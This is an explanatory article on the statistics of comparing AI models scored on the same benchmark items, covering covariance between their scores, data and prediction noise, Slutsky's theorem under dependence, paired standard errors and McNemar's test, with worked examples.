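# Comparing AI models on a shared test set when their scores, and the quantities they are divided by, are dependent

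## What does it mean to score several models on one test set?

A test set, or benchmark, is a collection of questions or tasks, called *items*, for measuring what an AI model can do, together with a rule for marking the answers. A model's *score* on an item is often 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average of these scores is the model's accuracy, which leaderboards and launch announcements report as a percentage. Evaluators usually run every model on the same items to make the comparison fair. Much of the recent work concerns large language models (LLMs), the systems that generate text for chatbots, but the statistics are the same for any kind of model.

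When several models answer the same test items, their scores are dependent. If the set contains more easy items than usual, every model's score rises. *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) points out that medical researchers face the same difficulty when they test one group of patients before and after a treatment. A further complication arises when analysts divide the gap between two models by an estimate of its uncertainty, or divide one model's score by another's, because the numerator and denominator both come from answers to the same items.

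### Two models and 1,000 items

Suppose that models A and B each answer the same 1,000 items once, with these results:

| | B right | B wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A right** | 600 | 100 | 700 |
| **A wrong** | 60 | 240 | 300 |
| **Total** | 660 | 340 | 1,000 |

A scores 0.70 and B scores 0.66, and they disagree on 16% of items. Kübler and colleagues use a table of this form to compare a model with a compressed copy of itself, where they take disagreement on about 10% of items as typical. A leaderboard normally publishes only the totals, which don't determine the inner cells. If A gets 700 of 1,000 items right and B gets 660, the number both get right could be anything from 360 to 660.

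Write Aᵢ for A's score on item i, and n for the number of items. The average is

Ā = (A₁ + A₂ + … + Aₙ) / n.

The *variance* is the mean of the squared distances (Aᵢ − Ā)² and measures how widely the scores spread around that average. For scores of 0 and 1 it simplifies to Ā(1 − Ā), which gives 0.70 × 0.30 = 0.21 for A and 0.66 × 0.34 = 0.2244 for B. Many formulas divide by n − 1 rather than n, which makes a negligible difference with 1,000 items. The square root of the variance is the standard deviation.

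The spread of single scores matters less here than the reliability of the average. The *standard error* estimates how far Ā would typically move if the evaluator repeated the exercise with a fresh set of 1,000 items:

SE(Ā) = √(Var(A) / n).

The standard error is 0.0145 for A and 0.0150 for B. Halving it takes four times as many items, because it is inversely proportional to the square root of n.

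Analysts use the *central limit theorem* to turn a standard error into a range. If the items are independent draws from one population and the scores have finite variance, then as n grows, the distribution of √n(Ā − μ) approaches a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean zero and variance Var(A), where μ is the model's true average over the whole population. Only the average becomes approximately normal, since each score is still zero or one. About 95% of a normal distribution lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its center, so *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends the 95% *confidence interval* Ā ± 1.96 × SE(Ā). This interval is 0.672 to 0.728 for A and 0.631 to 0.689 for B. Over many repetitions of the procedure, about 95% of the intervals would contain μ.

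None of these quantities uses the inner cells of the table. *Covariance* does. It is the mean, over items, of the product (Aᵢ − Ā)(Bᵢ − B̄), and it is positive when the two models tend to succeed on the same items. An equivalent formula is easier to compute: the average of the products minus the product of the averages. The product AᵢBᵢ equals 1 only when both models are right, so its average is 0.600, and

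Cov(A, B) = 0.600 − 0.70 × 0.66 = 0.138.

If two models had these accuracies but their successes were unrelated, both would be right on about 462 items. A and B are both right on 600, which is 138 more, and the covariance measures this excess. Dividing the covariance by the product of the two standard deviations gives the *correlation*, which always lies between −1 and 1. Here it is about 0.64.

When the items are independent draws, the covariance of the averages Ā and B̄ is 0.138/1,000, and their correlation is again 0.64. A set of items that gives A a higher average than expected will therefore probably do the same for B.

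### New items or new answers?

A standard error describes how much a result would vary if the evaluation were repeated, so it has no meaning until the analyst decides what counts as repeating it. The analyst could draw 1,000 new items or run the model again on the same 1,000 items.

The formulas above assume new items. Miller treats the items in a test set as random draws from a hypothetical, infinite population and aims to estimate the model's average over that population. Hardly anyone builds a benchmark this way. People write items, or collect them from old exams and code repositories, and then pick among them. Kübler and colleagues acknowledge this and adopt independent sampling as a modeling assumption. The assumption is reasonable as long as conclusions are limited to items much like those in the set, but it does not correct for a set that is unrepresentative of the work someone wants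 the model to do.

The other choice is to keep the benchmark fixed and let only the answers vary. In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced a guide to evaluation statistics in *New Report*, which names the two targets. *Benchmark accuracy* is performance on the items in the set, and *generalized accuracy* is performance across the wider universe of similar items. If a model always gives the same answer to the same item, a single run gives its benchmark accuracy exactly, but its generalized accuracy is still an estimate. The usual standard error, the standard deviation divided by √n, is right for generalized accuracy but too large for benchmark accuracy. NIST notes that some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, so the choice of target can change the conclusion of a comparison.

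### Data noise and prediction noise

Most language models pick each word partly at random, so the same model can get an item right on Monday and wrong on Tuesday. Miller writes the score on item i as

sᵢ = xᵢ + εᵢ,

where xᵢ is the model's expected score on that item, the share of right answers it would give over endless attempts, and εᵢ is the luck of the particular attempt. Write σᵢ² for the variance of that luck. The *law of total variance* then splits the variance of a score into two parts that add up exactly:

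Var(s) = Var(x) + E[σᵢ²],

where E stands for the average over the population of items. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls the variation from Var(x) *data noise*, because it comes from which items happened to enter the set, and the variation from E[σᵢ²] *prediction noise*, because it comes from the model's changing answers.

Miller works through a case in which the chance of a right answer varies evenly from 0 to 1 across items. The total variance is 1/4, of which 1/12 is data variance and 1/6 is prediction variance. If the evaluator averages K answers to each item, the prediction variance falls to 1/(6K) and the data variance stays at 1/12. Two answers per item cut the total by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of answers can cut it by more than two thirds, and reducing the rest requires more items.

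Lowering the model's *temperature*, the setting that controls how randomly it chooses each word, may only shift noise from the predictions to the data. In a true/false version of Miller's case, a temperature of zero means the model always gets a given item right or always gets it wrong. Prediction variance falls to zero, but data variance triples from 1/12 to 1/4. Wang found a similar shift on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code. When pairs of models were compared, most of the noise in the difference between their scores was prediction noise at a temperature of 0.8 and data noise at 0.2, but the total was about the same.

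Data noise is easy to overlook because rerunning a test never reveals it. Wang imagines 100 true/false items on which A gets 50 right and B gets 52, with no randomness in either model's answers. B will lead by two on every rerun. But each model's score would vary across new sets of 100 such items, with a standard deviation of about 5, so the lead is weak evidence that B is better in general. Wang criticizes Terminal-Bench, a test of AI agents at a computer's command line, for confidence intervals that reflect only prediction noise. Those intervals would be right for someone who cares only about those particular items, as in a driving theory test whose questions are all public.

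The balance between the two kinds of noise also differs from task to task, even when average scores are similar. The models that NIST tested averaged roughly 83% on each of two parts of BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks. On word problems about simple tables, the models were fairly consistent on any one item, but their results varied more between items. When judging whether logical arguments are valid, they were less consistent on any one item, but their results varied less between items.

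### Where the dependence comes from

Covariance splits in the same way as variance. By the law of total covariance,

Cov(A, B) = Cov(x_A, x_B) + E[Cov(A, B | item)],

where x_A and x_B are the two models' expected scores on an item. The last term is the covariance that remains once the item is fixed. Wang sets it to zero, since the models generate their answers to a given item independently of each other. On that assumption the whole 0.138 in the example comes from the items: what is easy for A tends to be easy for B.

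So for the same table of scores, the dependence between models depends on whether we imagine repeating the test with new items or only with new answers. With new items each time, Ā and B̄ have a correlation of about 0.64. If the 1,000 items stay fixed and only the answers vary, the two averages are independent, because A's luck on an item doesn't help predict B's.

The covariance also sets a minimum for A's data variance, which A's scores alone cannot do when there is only one answer per item. From those scores alone, A's variance of 0.21 could be all data noise, if A always succeeds on 70% of items and always fails on the rest, or all prediction noise, if A has a 70% chance on every item. In the second case, the covariance with B's scores would be zero. In general, the square of Cov(x_A, x_B) cannot exceed Var(x_A) × Var(x_B), where Var(x_A) is A's data variance, and Var(x_B) cannot exceed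 0.2244. Taking the table's figures as exact, at least 0.138²/0.2244, or about 0.085, of A's 0.21 must therefore be data variance.

A correlation of 0.64 is realistic. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, computed correlations from item-by-item results for 395 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking based on six benchmarks. The correlation between models from different providers was about 0.50, or 0.60 when the models were matched on accuracy. Average correlations within families of closely related models ranged from 0.66 to 0.86.

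Those figures are for the leaderboard's overall score, an equally weighted mean of the six benchmarks, and item-level correlations can be very different. In one family of five model variants that Yang and Chen trained themselves and tested on two benchmarks, the correlation was about 0.90 over all items pooled but 0.46 for the combined score. The smaller benchmark, with 1,319 math problems, accounted for 91% of the combined score's sampling variance, and the variants were much less alike on it. This gap does not arise on a single test set with independently drawn items, but an analyst cannot assume that a correlation for one kind of score holds for another.

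Models also tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models on multiple-choice questions from HELM, a leaderboard run at Stanford. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with one third if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. This agreement does not affect the covariance of right-or-wrong scores, because two wrong answers both score zero whether or not they match. But it does make a correlation of 0.5 between rival companies' models less surprising.

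Dependence between a numerator and its denominator is a separate issue that arises even with one model. Suppose an analyst measures A's lead over a fixed pass mark in units of A's standard error. For scores of 0 and 1, the standard error is √(Ā(1 − Ā)/n), so the average Ā determines it completely. If A had answered 800 items correctly instead of 700, the lead would have grown and the standard error would have shrunk from 0.0145 to 0.0126. Slutsky's theorem, the standard result on dividing by an estimated quantity, determines whether this dependence matters.

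Model comparisons use two kinds of denominator. A test statistic divides the gap between A and B, here 0.04, by the standard error of that gap, which a paired test computes from the differences on individual items. A ratio metric divides one score by another, as in 0.70/0.66, which puts A about 6% ahead of B in relative terms. As the number of items grows, the standard error shrinks toward zero, while B's score approaches B's true accuracy. With a finite number of items, errors in both scores affect the ratio, but they partly cancel because they tend to be in the same direction.

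## Does Slutsky's theorem require independence?

Slutsky's theorem does not require independence. It lets an analyst divide one random quantity by another and, in large samples, treat the second as a fixed number. The second quantity must converge to a constant, which must be nonzero if the analyst divides by it, but the two quantities can depend on each other in any way. People probably think the theorem requires independence because dependence does matter when both quantities stay random in the limit. In that case, their separate limits do not determine the distribution of their sum, product or ratio.

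### What the theorem states

A random quantity can approach a limit in several senses. Yₙ converges *in probability* to c if, for every margin ε > 0,

P(|Yₙ − c| > ε) → 0 as n grows.

The law of large numbers implies that A's accuracy on n independently drawn items converges in probability to A's accuracy over the whole population. Slutsky's theorem needs only convergence in probability. *Almost sure* convergence is stronger and requires the sequence of values itself to converge with probability one. Suppose the Yₙ are independent, and Yₙ equals 1 with probability 1/n and 0 otherwise. Then Yₙ converges to 0 in probability, but not almost surely, because with probability one it equals 1 infinitely often.

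*Convergence in distribution* is weaker than either. Xₙ converges in distribution to X if P(Xₙ ≤ x) approaches P(X ≤ x) at every x where P(X ≤ x) has no jump. The central limit theorem is a result of this kind. Lockhart's *Convergence in Distribution* (2011) starts from an equivalent definition, in which the expected value of f(Xₙ) approaches that of f(X) for every bounded continuous function f. Neither definition requires Xₙ to be close to X. For example, if Z has a standard normal distribution (mean 0, variance 1), so does −Z, so a sequence that always equals −Z converges in distribution to Z. But convergence in distribution to a constant c does imply convergence in probability to c.

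Now suppose that Xₙ converges in distribution to X, and Yₙ converges in probability to a constant c. Slutsky's theorem states that, in distribution,

Xₙ + Yₙ → X + c,

XₙYₙ → cX,

Xₙ / Yₙ → X / c, provided c ≠ 0.

StatLect's *Slutsky's theorem* gives a more general form, in which g(Xₙ, Yₙ) converges to g(X, c) for any continuous function g.

The theorem is named after Evgenii Slutsky. Seneta writes in *Slutsky, Evgenii Evgenievich* that Slutsky's 1925 paper did much to clarify convergence in probability, although Francesco Paolo Cantelli had anticipated some of it. In Seneta's version of the theorem, if Xₙ converges in probability to X and f is continuous, then f(Xₙ) converges in probability to f(X). Statisticians now mostly use the name for the mixed version above, with one limit in distribution and one in probability, which some call Cramér's theorem.

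### The proof

The first step is to show that the pair (Xₙ, Yₙ) converges *jointly* to (X, c), which means that E f(Xₙ, Yₙ) approaches E f(X, c) for every bounded continuous function f of two variables. Duchi (2021), in *Convergence of Random Variables*, lists a useful shortcut: it is enough to check functions that take values between 0 and 1 and never change by more than the distance between their inputs. For any such f,

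|E f(Xₙ, Yₙ) − E f(X, c)| ≤ |E f(Xₙ, Yₙ) − E f(Xₙ, c)| + |E f(Xₙ, c) − E f(X, c)|.

The last term goes to zero because, with c held fixed, f is a bounded continuous function of Xₙ alone, and Xₙ converges in distribution. In the term before it, both inputs contain the same Xₙ, so they are only |Yₙ − c| apart. If that distance is at most ε, the two values of f differ by at most ε. If it is larger, they still differ by at most 1. Therefore

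|E f(Xₙ, Yₙ) − E f(Xₙ, c)| ≤ ε + P(|Yₙ − c| > ε).

The probability on the right goes to zero, and ε can be as small as we like, so the whole expression goes to zero. The argument uses only one fact about Yₙ, that it is very likely to be near c, so it works for any joint distribution of Xₙ and Yₙ.

The second step is the *continuous mapping theorem*, which Henry Mann and Abraham Wald proved in 1943. Pratt, in *On a General Concept of "In Probability"*, describes one of their papers as a general theory, with a convenient notation, for deriving results about limits of random quantities. If a random vector converges in distribution, a continuous function of that vector converges in distribution to the same function of the limit. Addition and multiplication are continuous everywhere, and x/y is continuous except at y = 0, where it is undefined. The theorem still applies to division when c ≠ 0,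 because the function only has to be continuous on a set that contains the limit with probability one, and the second coordinate of the limit (X, c) is always c.

Nobel (2023), in *Tools for Extending Weak Convergence*, calls the first step the gluing lemma. The lemma holds because a random variable and a constant have only one possible joint distribution. In the example of models A and B, the two totals did not determine how many items both got right. If B had got every item right, its score would be constant across items, and the number both got right would have to be A's total, 700. A constant is also independent of every random variable, so the limits X and c are independent even when Xₙ and Yₙ are not.

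A computer-checked proof confirms that Slutsky's theorem does not require independence. In *Statistical Theory in the Age of Machine-Assisted Mathematics*, Coretto (2026) used Lean, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from stated assumptions. One of Coretto's cases is the standard argument that a maximum likelihood estimate, the parameter value under which the observed data are most probable, has an approximately normal error. The argument divides a scaled sum by an average calculated from the same observations, and it uses the version of Slutsky's theorem in Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library. The checked theorem assumes a central limit theorem for the sum, convergence of the average to a nonzero constant, and some technical conditions. It does not assume that the sum and the average are independent.

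### A denominator that the numerator determines

The earlier comparison of A with a fixed pass mark is an extreme case of dependence, because Ā determines the standard error completely. Suppose that A's true accuracy is 0.70 and the pass mark is also 0.70. The test statistic is

T = √n(Ā − 0.70) / √(Ā(1 − Ā)).

Near 0.70, the denominator falls as Ā rises, so the correlation between numerator and denominator is close to −1, and it moves closer to −1 as n grows. But the denominator also varies less as n grows. With 1,000 items, it lies between about 0.445 and 0.470 in 95% of repetitions. With 100,000 items, that range narrows to between 0.4570 and 0.4595, around a true value of 0.4583. Slutsky's theorem therefore applies despite the dependence, and T converges to a standard normal distribution.

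With a finite number of items, the dependence has a small effect. If the analyst knew the true standard deviation, 0.4583, A's score would differ significantly from the pass mark at the 5% level when A got at least 729 or at most 671 of 1,000 items right. With the estimated standard deviation, the cutoffs are 728 and 670. The estimated standard deviation is smaller when A's score is higher, which moves each cutoff down by one item.

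The same reasoning covers scores of any kind with finite, nonzero variance. *Some Basic Large Sample Theory*, a chapter of lecture notes, applies it to the one-sample t-statistic, √n(X̄ − μ)/S, in which the mean X̄ and the standard deviation S come from the same observations. Apart from a factor of n/(n − 1), which approaches 1, S² equals the average of (Xᵢ − μ)² minus (X̄ − μ)². The average converges to the true variance σ² and the subtracted term to zero, so S converges to σ and the t-statistic approaches a standard normal distribution, even if the scores are far from normal.

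The chapter also contains the product √n(X̄ − μ) × (X̄ − μ), whose factors are completely dependent because the first is √n times the second. The first converges in distribution to a normal variable and the second converges in probability to zero, so Slutsky's theorem still applies and the product converges to zero.

Some of the confusion may come from Student's t-distribution, the exact small-sample result that most people learn first. It is the distribution of a standard normal variable divided by the square root of an *independent* variance estimate. The mean and variance of a normal sample meet this condition. For scores of 0 and 1, the sample mean determines the sample variance, so the exact result does not apply, but the large-sample result does.

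Recent work on AI evaluation and prediction uses Slutsky's theorem in the same way. *Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) proves that an estimated variance converges in probability to the true variance V, so its square root converges to √V by continuous mapping. The paper then divides the estimation error by that square root to get 95% confidence intervals, which contain the true value with a probability that approaches 95%. None of these steps requires the error to be independent of the estimated variance.

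### What fails when both limits are random

Let Z be standard normal, and for every n let Xₙ = Z and Yₙ = −Z. Both sequences converge in distribution to a standard normal variable, since every term already has that distribution. Their sum Xₙ + Yₙ is always zero, whereas the sum of two independent standard normal variables has variance 2. Dependence can also change the distribution of a product. If Xₙ and Yₙ both equal Z, their product is Z², which is never negative, while the product of two independent standard normal variables is negative half the time.

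For ratios the difference is even larger. Z/Z is always 1, but the ratio of two independent standard normal variables has a *Cauchy distribution*, a bell-shaped curve with such heavy tails that it has no mean or variance. Between these extremes lies a range of other possibilities. If X and Y are jointly normal, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and have correlation ρ, then Var(X + Y) = 2 + 2ρ. Writing X as ρY + √(1 − ρ²)W, with W standard normal and independent of Y, gives

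X/Y = ρ + √(1 − ρ²) × W/Y,

which is a Cauchy variable centered at ρ.

| Correlation of X and Y | Variance of X + Y | Distribution of X/Y |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | always −1 |
| 0 | 2 | Cauchy, half its values between −1 and 1 |
| 0.64 | 3.28 | Cauchy, half its values between −0.13 and 1.41 |
| 1 | 4 | always 1 |

X and Y have the same separate distributions in every row. An analyst who knows only those distributions cannot tell which row applies.

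Two sequences can each converge in distribution without having a joint limit. In Nobel's example, Xₙ = Z and Yₙ = (−1)ⁿZ, where Z is standard normal. Both sequences have a standard normal distribution at every n, but their sum alternates between 0 and 2Z, so it does not converge in distribution. This can happen because Yₙ converges only in distribution. If both sequences converged in probability, even to random limits, the pair would converge too.

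The online textbook chapter *Slutsky's Theorem* extends the continuous mapping theorem to several random quantities on the condition that each converges in distribution separately. This condition is too weak, which is the opposite mistake from requiring independence. A counterexample is the pair Z and −Z, where Z is standard normal. Each has the same distribution as it would in a pair of independent standard normal variables, but Z and −Z always sum to zero, while the sum of the independent pair varies. The chapter's proof of Slutsky's theorem still reaches the right conclusion because one of the limits is a constant, and in that case separate convergence is enough. The chapter's simulation could not have exposed the mistake because it multiplies normal draws by 2 + e⁻ⁿ, which approaches 2 but is not random.

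### Finding the joint limit

When Xₙ and Yₙ both have random limits, independence is sufficient but not necessary for joint convergence. If Xₙ and Yₙ are independent at every n and each converges in distribution, then the pair converges in distribution to independent copies of the two limits. Two models' scores on a shared test set are rarely independent.

The usual alternative is the *multivariate central limit theorem*, which applies to several averages at once. If the items are drawn independently, the score pairs (Aᵢ, Bᵢ) are independent across items, even though the two scores within a pair are dependent. The scaled errors √n(Ā − μ_A) and √n(B̄ − μ_B) then converge jointly to a two-dimensional normal distribution with the same variances and covariance as the item scores.

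A result called the *Cramér–Wold device*, which Harald Cramér and Herman Wold published in 1936, reduces this to the ordinary central limit theorem. A sequence of random vectors converges in distribution if and only if every fixed weighted sum of its coordinates converges to the same weighted sum of the limit's coordinates. For any weights a and b, the quantity aAᵢ + bBᵢ is a single number for each item, so the ordinary theorem applies to its average. The limiting variance is

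a²Var(A) + 2ab Cov(A, B) + b²Var(B),

which is the variance of the same weighted sum under a two-dimensional normal distribution. Because this holds for all a and b, the pair converges jointly.

For the two models in the example, the variances are 0.21 and 0.2244 and the covariance is 0.138. If an evaluator averages the two models' scores to measure how hard a test is for current systems, a and b are both one half. The variance of the average is then 0.1776, which gives a standard error of 0.0133 with 1,000 items. Leaving out the covariance would give a standard error of 0.0104, which is 22% too small.

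The Cramér–Wold device requires every weighted sum to converge, so checking Ā and B̄ separately is not enough. Even when two variables are each normal, their covariance may not determine their joint distribution. For example, let X be standard normal, and let Y be X or −X depending on an independent fair coin toss. Then X and Y are both standard normal and their covariance is zero, but their sum is exactly zero half the time, so they are not jointly normal. The covariance determines how the errors in Ā and B̄ combine in the limit only because the multivariate central limit theorem guarantees that the limit is jointly normal.

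Some problems require a different proof of joint convergence. *SLIM* (2025) studies a randomized procedure that approximates the estimate an analyst would get from the full dataset. There are two errors, the difference between the full-data estimate and the truth and the difference between the randomized result and the full-data estimate, and both depend on the same data. *SLIM* proves that these errors converge jointly to independent limits, using *stable convergence*, a stronger form of convergence in distribution that also holds jointly with quantities the data determine. Dependent quantities can therefore have independent limits even when neither limit is a constant.

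### Does dependence break the joint-convergence step?

Slutsky's theorem does not require independence, so it can justify dividing the difference between two models' scores by a standard error even though their answers to the same items are dependent. If the denominator converges to a constant, joint convergence follows from the two separate limits, as the proof shows for any form of dependence. Dependence need not prevent joint convergence when both limits are random, either. For example, the pair (Z, −Z) converges jointly, and continuous mapping gives a sum of zero. It would be a mistake to replace that joint limit with a pair of independent normal variables.

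The objection is right that separate convergence is not enough when both limits are random. Dependence can also cause an error unrelated to the joint-convergence step, because a standard error that omits the covariance may converge to the wrong constant. Suppose the variances and covariance in the earlier example are the true ones. Dividing the average of the two models' scores by the standard error without the covariance then gives a statistic that converges to a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1.28 instead of 1. A test designed to give false positives 5% of the time would give them about 12.5% of the time. Slutsky's theorem applies to this statistic and correctly predicts the inflated false positive rate. For a difference between models, the covariance enters with a minus sign, so omitting a positive covariance makes the standard error too large.

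*CollabEval* (2026) proposes a method for evaluating several models together. Its proof uses Slutsky's theorem to preserve convergence in distribution and calculates the limiting variance separately. For a single model, the optimal version of the method reduces that variance by an amount proportional to the square of the covariance between the model's scores and predictions of those scores. Assuming that this covariance is zero would remove the method's advantage.

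### A checklist for dividing one random quantity by another

1. Has the analyst put the numerator and denominator on a suitable scale? A standard error shrinks to zero as items accumulate, and so does the error it measures, so the analyst should multiply both by √n before looking for limits. Lockhart shows why the scale matters with two normal variables that both have variance 1/n, one with mean 1/√n and the other with mean 0. Both converge to zero, but after multiplication by √n their means are 1 and 0, however large n becomes.

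2. Does the denominator settle to a nonzero constant? If it does, Slutsky's theorem applies and dependence on the numerator needs no correction in large samples. A standard error may not settle if the items form only a few clusters, and a score used as a denominator causes trouble when it is near zero. Coretto identifies a subtler gap for denominators that contain an estimated parameter. The ordinary law of large numbers covers each fixed parameter value, but a sequence of functions can converge to zero at every fixed point and still equal 1 along a moving sequence of points. Uniform convergence, which controls all nearby parameter values at once, closes the gap if the estimate converges and the limiting function is continuous.

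3. Is it the right constant? For a test statistic, the denominator should converge to the standard deviation of the scaled numerator, including any covariance between the scores that make it up.

4. If the denominator stays random, does the analyst know the joint limit? If so, the continuous mapping theorem gives the distribution of the ratio, provided the limiting denominator is nonzero with probability one. If the analyst knows only the two separate limits, the distribution of the ratio remains undetermined.

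## Is the difference between two models' scores valid on shared items?

An analyst can validly test the difference between two models' scores on shared items, as long as the standard error includes the covariance. The simplest way to include it is to subtract B's score from A's on every item, which leaves one list of differences. If the items are independent draws, so are the differences, and the analyst can treat them like the scores of a single model. In the earlier example, A leads B by four points on 1,000 items, a lead that is clearly significant with the correct standard error but narrowly misses significance at the 5% level if the covariance is ignored.

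### One difference per item

The *paired difference* on item i is Dᵢ = Aᵢ − Bᵢ. If each item is scored 0 or 1, Dᵢ is 1 when only A is right, −1 when only B is right, and 0 when the models agree. The average difference D̄ equals Ā − B̄, so pairing leaves the estimated lead at 0.04 and changes only the standard error.

The variance of the difference follows from squaring. A difference D lies (A − μ_A) − (B − μ_B) away from its mean, where μ_A and μ_B are the true accuracies. The square of this distance contains the two squared terms and a cross term, −2(A − μ_A)(B − μ_B). Averaging over items gives

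Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B).

For the two models, the variance of the difference is 0.21 + 0.2244 − 2 × 0.138 = 0.1584. Computing it directly from the differences also gives 0.1584, because Dᵢ² is 1 on the 160 items where the models disagree and 0 on the rest, which makes the variance 0.160 − 0.04². The *paired standard error* is therefore √(0.1584/1,000) = 0.0126.

Dividing the lead by its standard error gives a *z-score* of 0.04/0.0126 = 3.18. Two equally accurate models would produce a z-score at least that far from zero about 0.15% of the time. The unpaired calculation leaves out the covariance, which treats the two models' responses as independent. The standard error is then √(0.4344/1,000) = 0.0208 and the z-score is 1.92, and equally accurate models would produce one at least that far from zero about 5.5% of the time. Abbas, Waggoner and Olive (2025), who maintain Inspect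 Evals, a public collection of more than 70 AI tests, describe both calculations in *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations*.

The numerator and denominator of the paired z-score are computed from the same differences, so they are dependent. If the proportions in the table are the true ones, the average difference and its estimated standard deviation have a correlation of about 0.15. This correlation stays the same as n grows, but the estimated standard deviation of the differences varies less around its true value of 0.398. In 95% of repetitions, it lies between about 0.369 and 0.425 with 1,000 items, and between 0.395 and 0.401 with 100,000.

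The central limit theorem makes √n(D̄ − δ) approximately normal, where δ is the true gap, and the law of large numbers makes the estimated standard deviation converge to a constant. Slutsky's theorem then allows us to divide the first by the second. The only extra condition is that the constant is not zero, which rules out two models that score the same on every item.

### The same totals can support different conclusions

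The totals of 700 and 660 give a lead of four points however many items both models get right, but the strength of the evidence varies enormously:

| Items both models get right | Covariance | Standard error of the difference | z-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 360 | −0.102 | 0.0253 | 1.58 |
| 462 | 0 | 0.0208 | 1.92 |
| 600 | 0.138 | 0.0126 | 3.18 |
| 660 | 0.198 | 0.0062 | 6.45 |

A reader who sees only the totals cannot tell which row applies. Comparing the separate confidence intervals for A and B does not help either, because they overlap even in the third row, where the difference is highly significant. Miller recommends publishing the differences between models, their paired standard errors and the correlations between scores. In an illustration with two fictional models and three tests, a casual reader would favor one model, but the only significant difference favors the other.

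Omitting a positive covariance makes a test too conservative. Suppose two equally accurate models have scores with a correlation of 0.64. The unpaired z-score then converges to a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.6 instead of 1, so a test designed to give false positives 5% of the time gives them about 0.1% of the time. The test also misses more real differences. If A's true lead is four points and the table's proportions are the true ones, a paired test on 1,000 items detects the lead about 89% of the time, compared with about 47% for an unpaired test.

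Omitting a negative covariance has the opposite effect. If the correlation between two equally accurate models' scores were −0.47, roughly as in the first row of the table, the unpaired test would give false positives about 11% of the time. Such a correlation requires models with opposite strengths, such as one good at law and poor at code and another the reverse, on a test that mixes the two subjects. It is probably rare among general-purpose language models. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, found correlations of 0.45 to 0.99 between models ranked next to each other in the top ten on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with 12,032 items.

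### McNemar's test

For right-or-wrong scores, the usual paired test is one that the psychologist Quinn McNemar published in 1947. It uses only two numbers: b, the items that only A gets right, and c, the items that only B gets right. Here b is 100 and c is 60, so

z = (b − c) / √(b + c) = 40 / √160 = 3.16.

A's true accuracy minus B's equals the probability that only A is right minus the probability that only B is right. If the models are equally accurate, those probabilities are equal, so which model is right on an item that only one gets right is like a fair coin toss. Out of 160 such items, we would expect A to get about 80 right, with a standard deviation of 6.32. A got 100 right, which is 3.16 standard deviations above 80.

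The result differs slightly from the paired z-score of 3.18 because McNemar's test calculates the variance as if the models were equally accurate. The average difference would then be zero, so nothing is subtracted from 0.160. The two versions are nearly identical unless the lead is very large. Some analysts also apply a *continuity correction* to allow for counts being whole numbers. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026), a comparison of 19 models, subtracts 1 from the absolute difference between b and c before squaring it and dividing by b + c. For A and B, this lowers the z-score to 3.08.

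McNemar's test also divides one random quantity by another. After scaling, its denominator is the square root of the share of items on which the models disagree. When the models are equally accurate, this share is uncorrelated with the average difference, but they are still dependent. For example, if the models disagree on exactly one item, b − c must be 1 or −1. Slutsky's theorem still applies because the share converges to the true probability of disagreement, provided that probability is above zero.

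The items on which the models agree don't affect McNemar's z-score. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) illustrates this with 20 problems. A new method solves eight problems that the old one gets wrong and fails on one that the old one gets right, and the other 11 don't enter the test. Because the methods disagree on only nine problems, the paper uses exact coin-toss probabilities instead of the normal approximation.

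The number of items on which the models agree does affect the size of the lead. If A wins 100 disagreements and B wins 60, McNemar's z-score is 3.16 whether the test has 160 items or 100,000, but A leads by 25 percentage points on the shorter test and by 0.04 points on the longer one. Analysts should therefore report the difference and its confidence interval along with the test result. For the original 1,000 items, the paired 95% interval for A's lead is 1.5 to 6.5 points.

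The *bootstrap*, another common method, draws many new sets of items from the original set, with replacement, and recalculates the lead in each. Wang shows that the bootstrap, the paired standard error and the sign test (on which McNemar's test is based) give essentially the same answer when the lead is small compared with the rate of disagreement. The bootstrap has to keep each item's two scores together. If an analyst resamples A's and B's scores separately, the covariance disappears and the result is an unpaired test.

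### How many items does a comparison need?

Miller combines pairing with repeated answers in one formula. Suppose model A answers each item K_A times and model B answers it K_B times, and the analyst averages the answers. The variance of the difference on a single item is then

ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B,

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the two models' average prediction variances and

ω² = Var(x_A) + Var(x_B) − 2Cov(x_A, x_B)

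is the data variance of the difference. As before, x_A and x_B are the models' expected scores on an item. Pairing reduces ω² because it removes the difficulty that the models share. It does not reduce the prediction variances, which come from each model's own luck, but averaging more answers does.

An analyst who wants to compare only benchmark accuracy, not generalized accuracy, can drop ω² altogether.

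To choose the number of items, an analyst needs three settings: the acceptable rate of false positives, the acceptable rate of missed differences and the smallest true gap δ worth detecting. With a 5% false positive rate, the observed gap has to exceed 1.96 standard errors. To clear that threshold 80% of the time, the true gap has to be another 0.84 standard errors higher, or 2.80 in total. Setting δ equal to 2.80 standard errors and solving for n gives

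n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B) / δ².

For A and B, the expression in the second pair of parentheses is 0.1584, so detecting a four-point gap takes about 777 shared items. If the two models answered separate sets of items, each set would need about 2,131.

Miller's worked example contains an arithmetic error. Each model has a data variance of 1/12, as in the earlier case of evenly spread chances, and the correlation between their expected scores is 0.5. Without pairing, the data variance of the difference is 1/12 + 1/12 = 1/6. According to the paper, pairing reduces this to 1/9. But the covariance is 0.5 × 1/12 = 1/24, so the paper's own formula gives

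ω² = 1/6 − 2 × 1/24 = 1/12.

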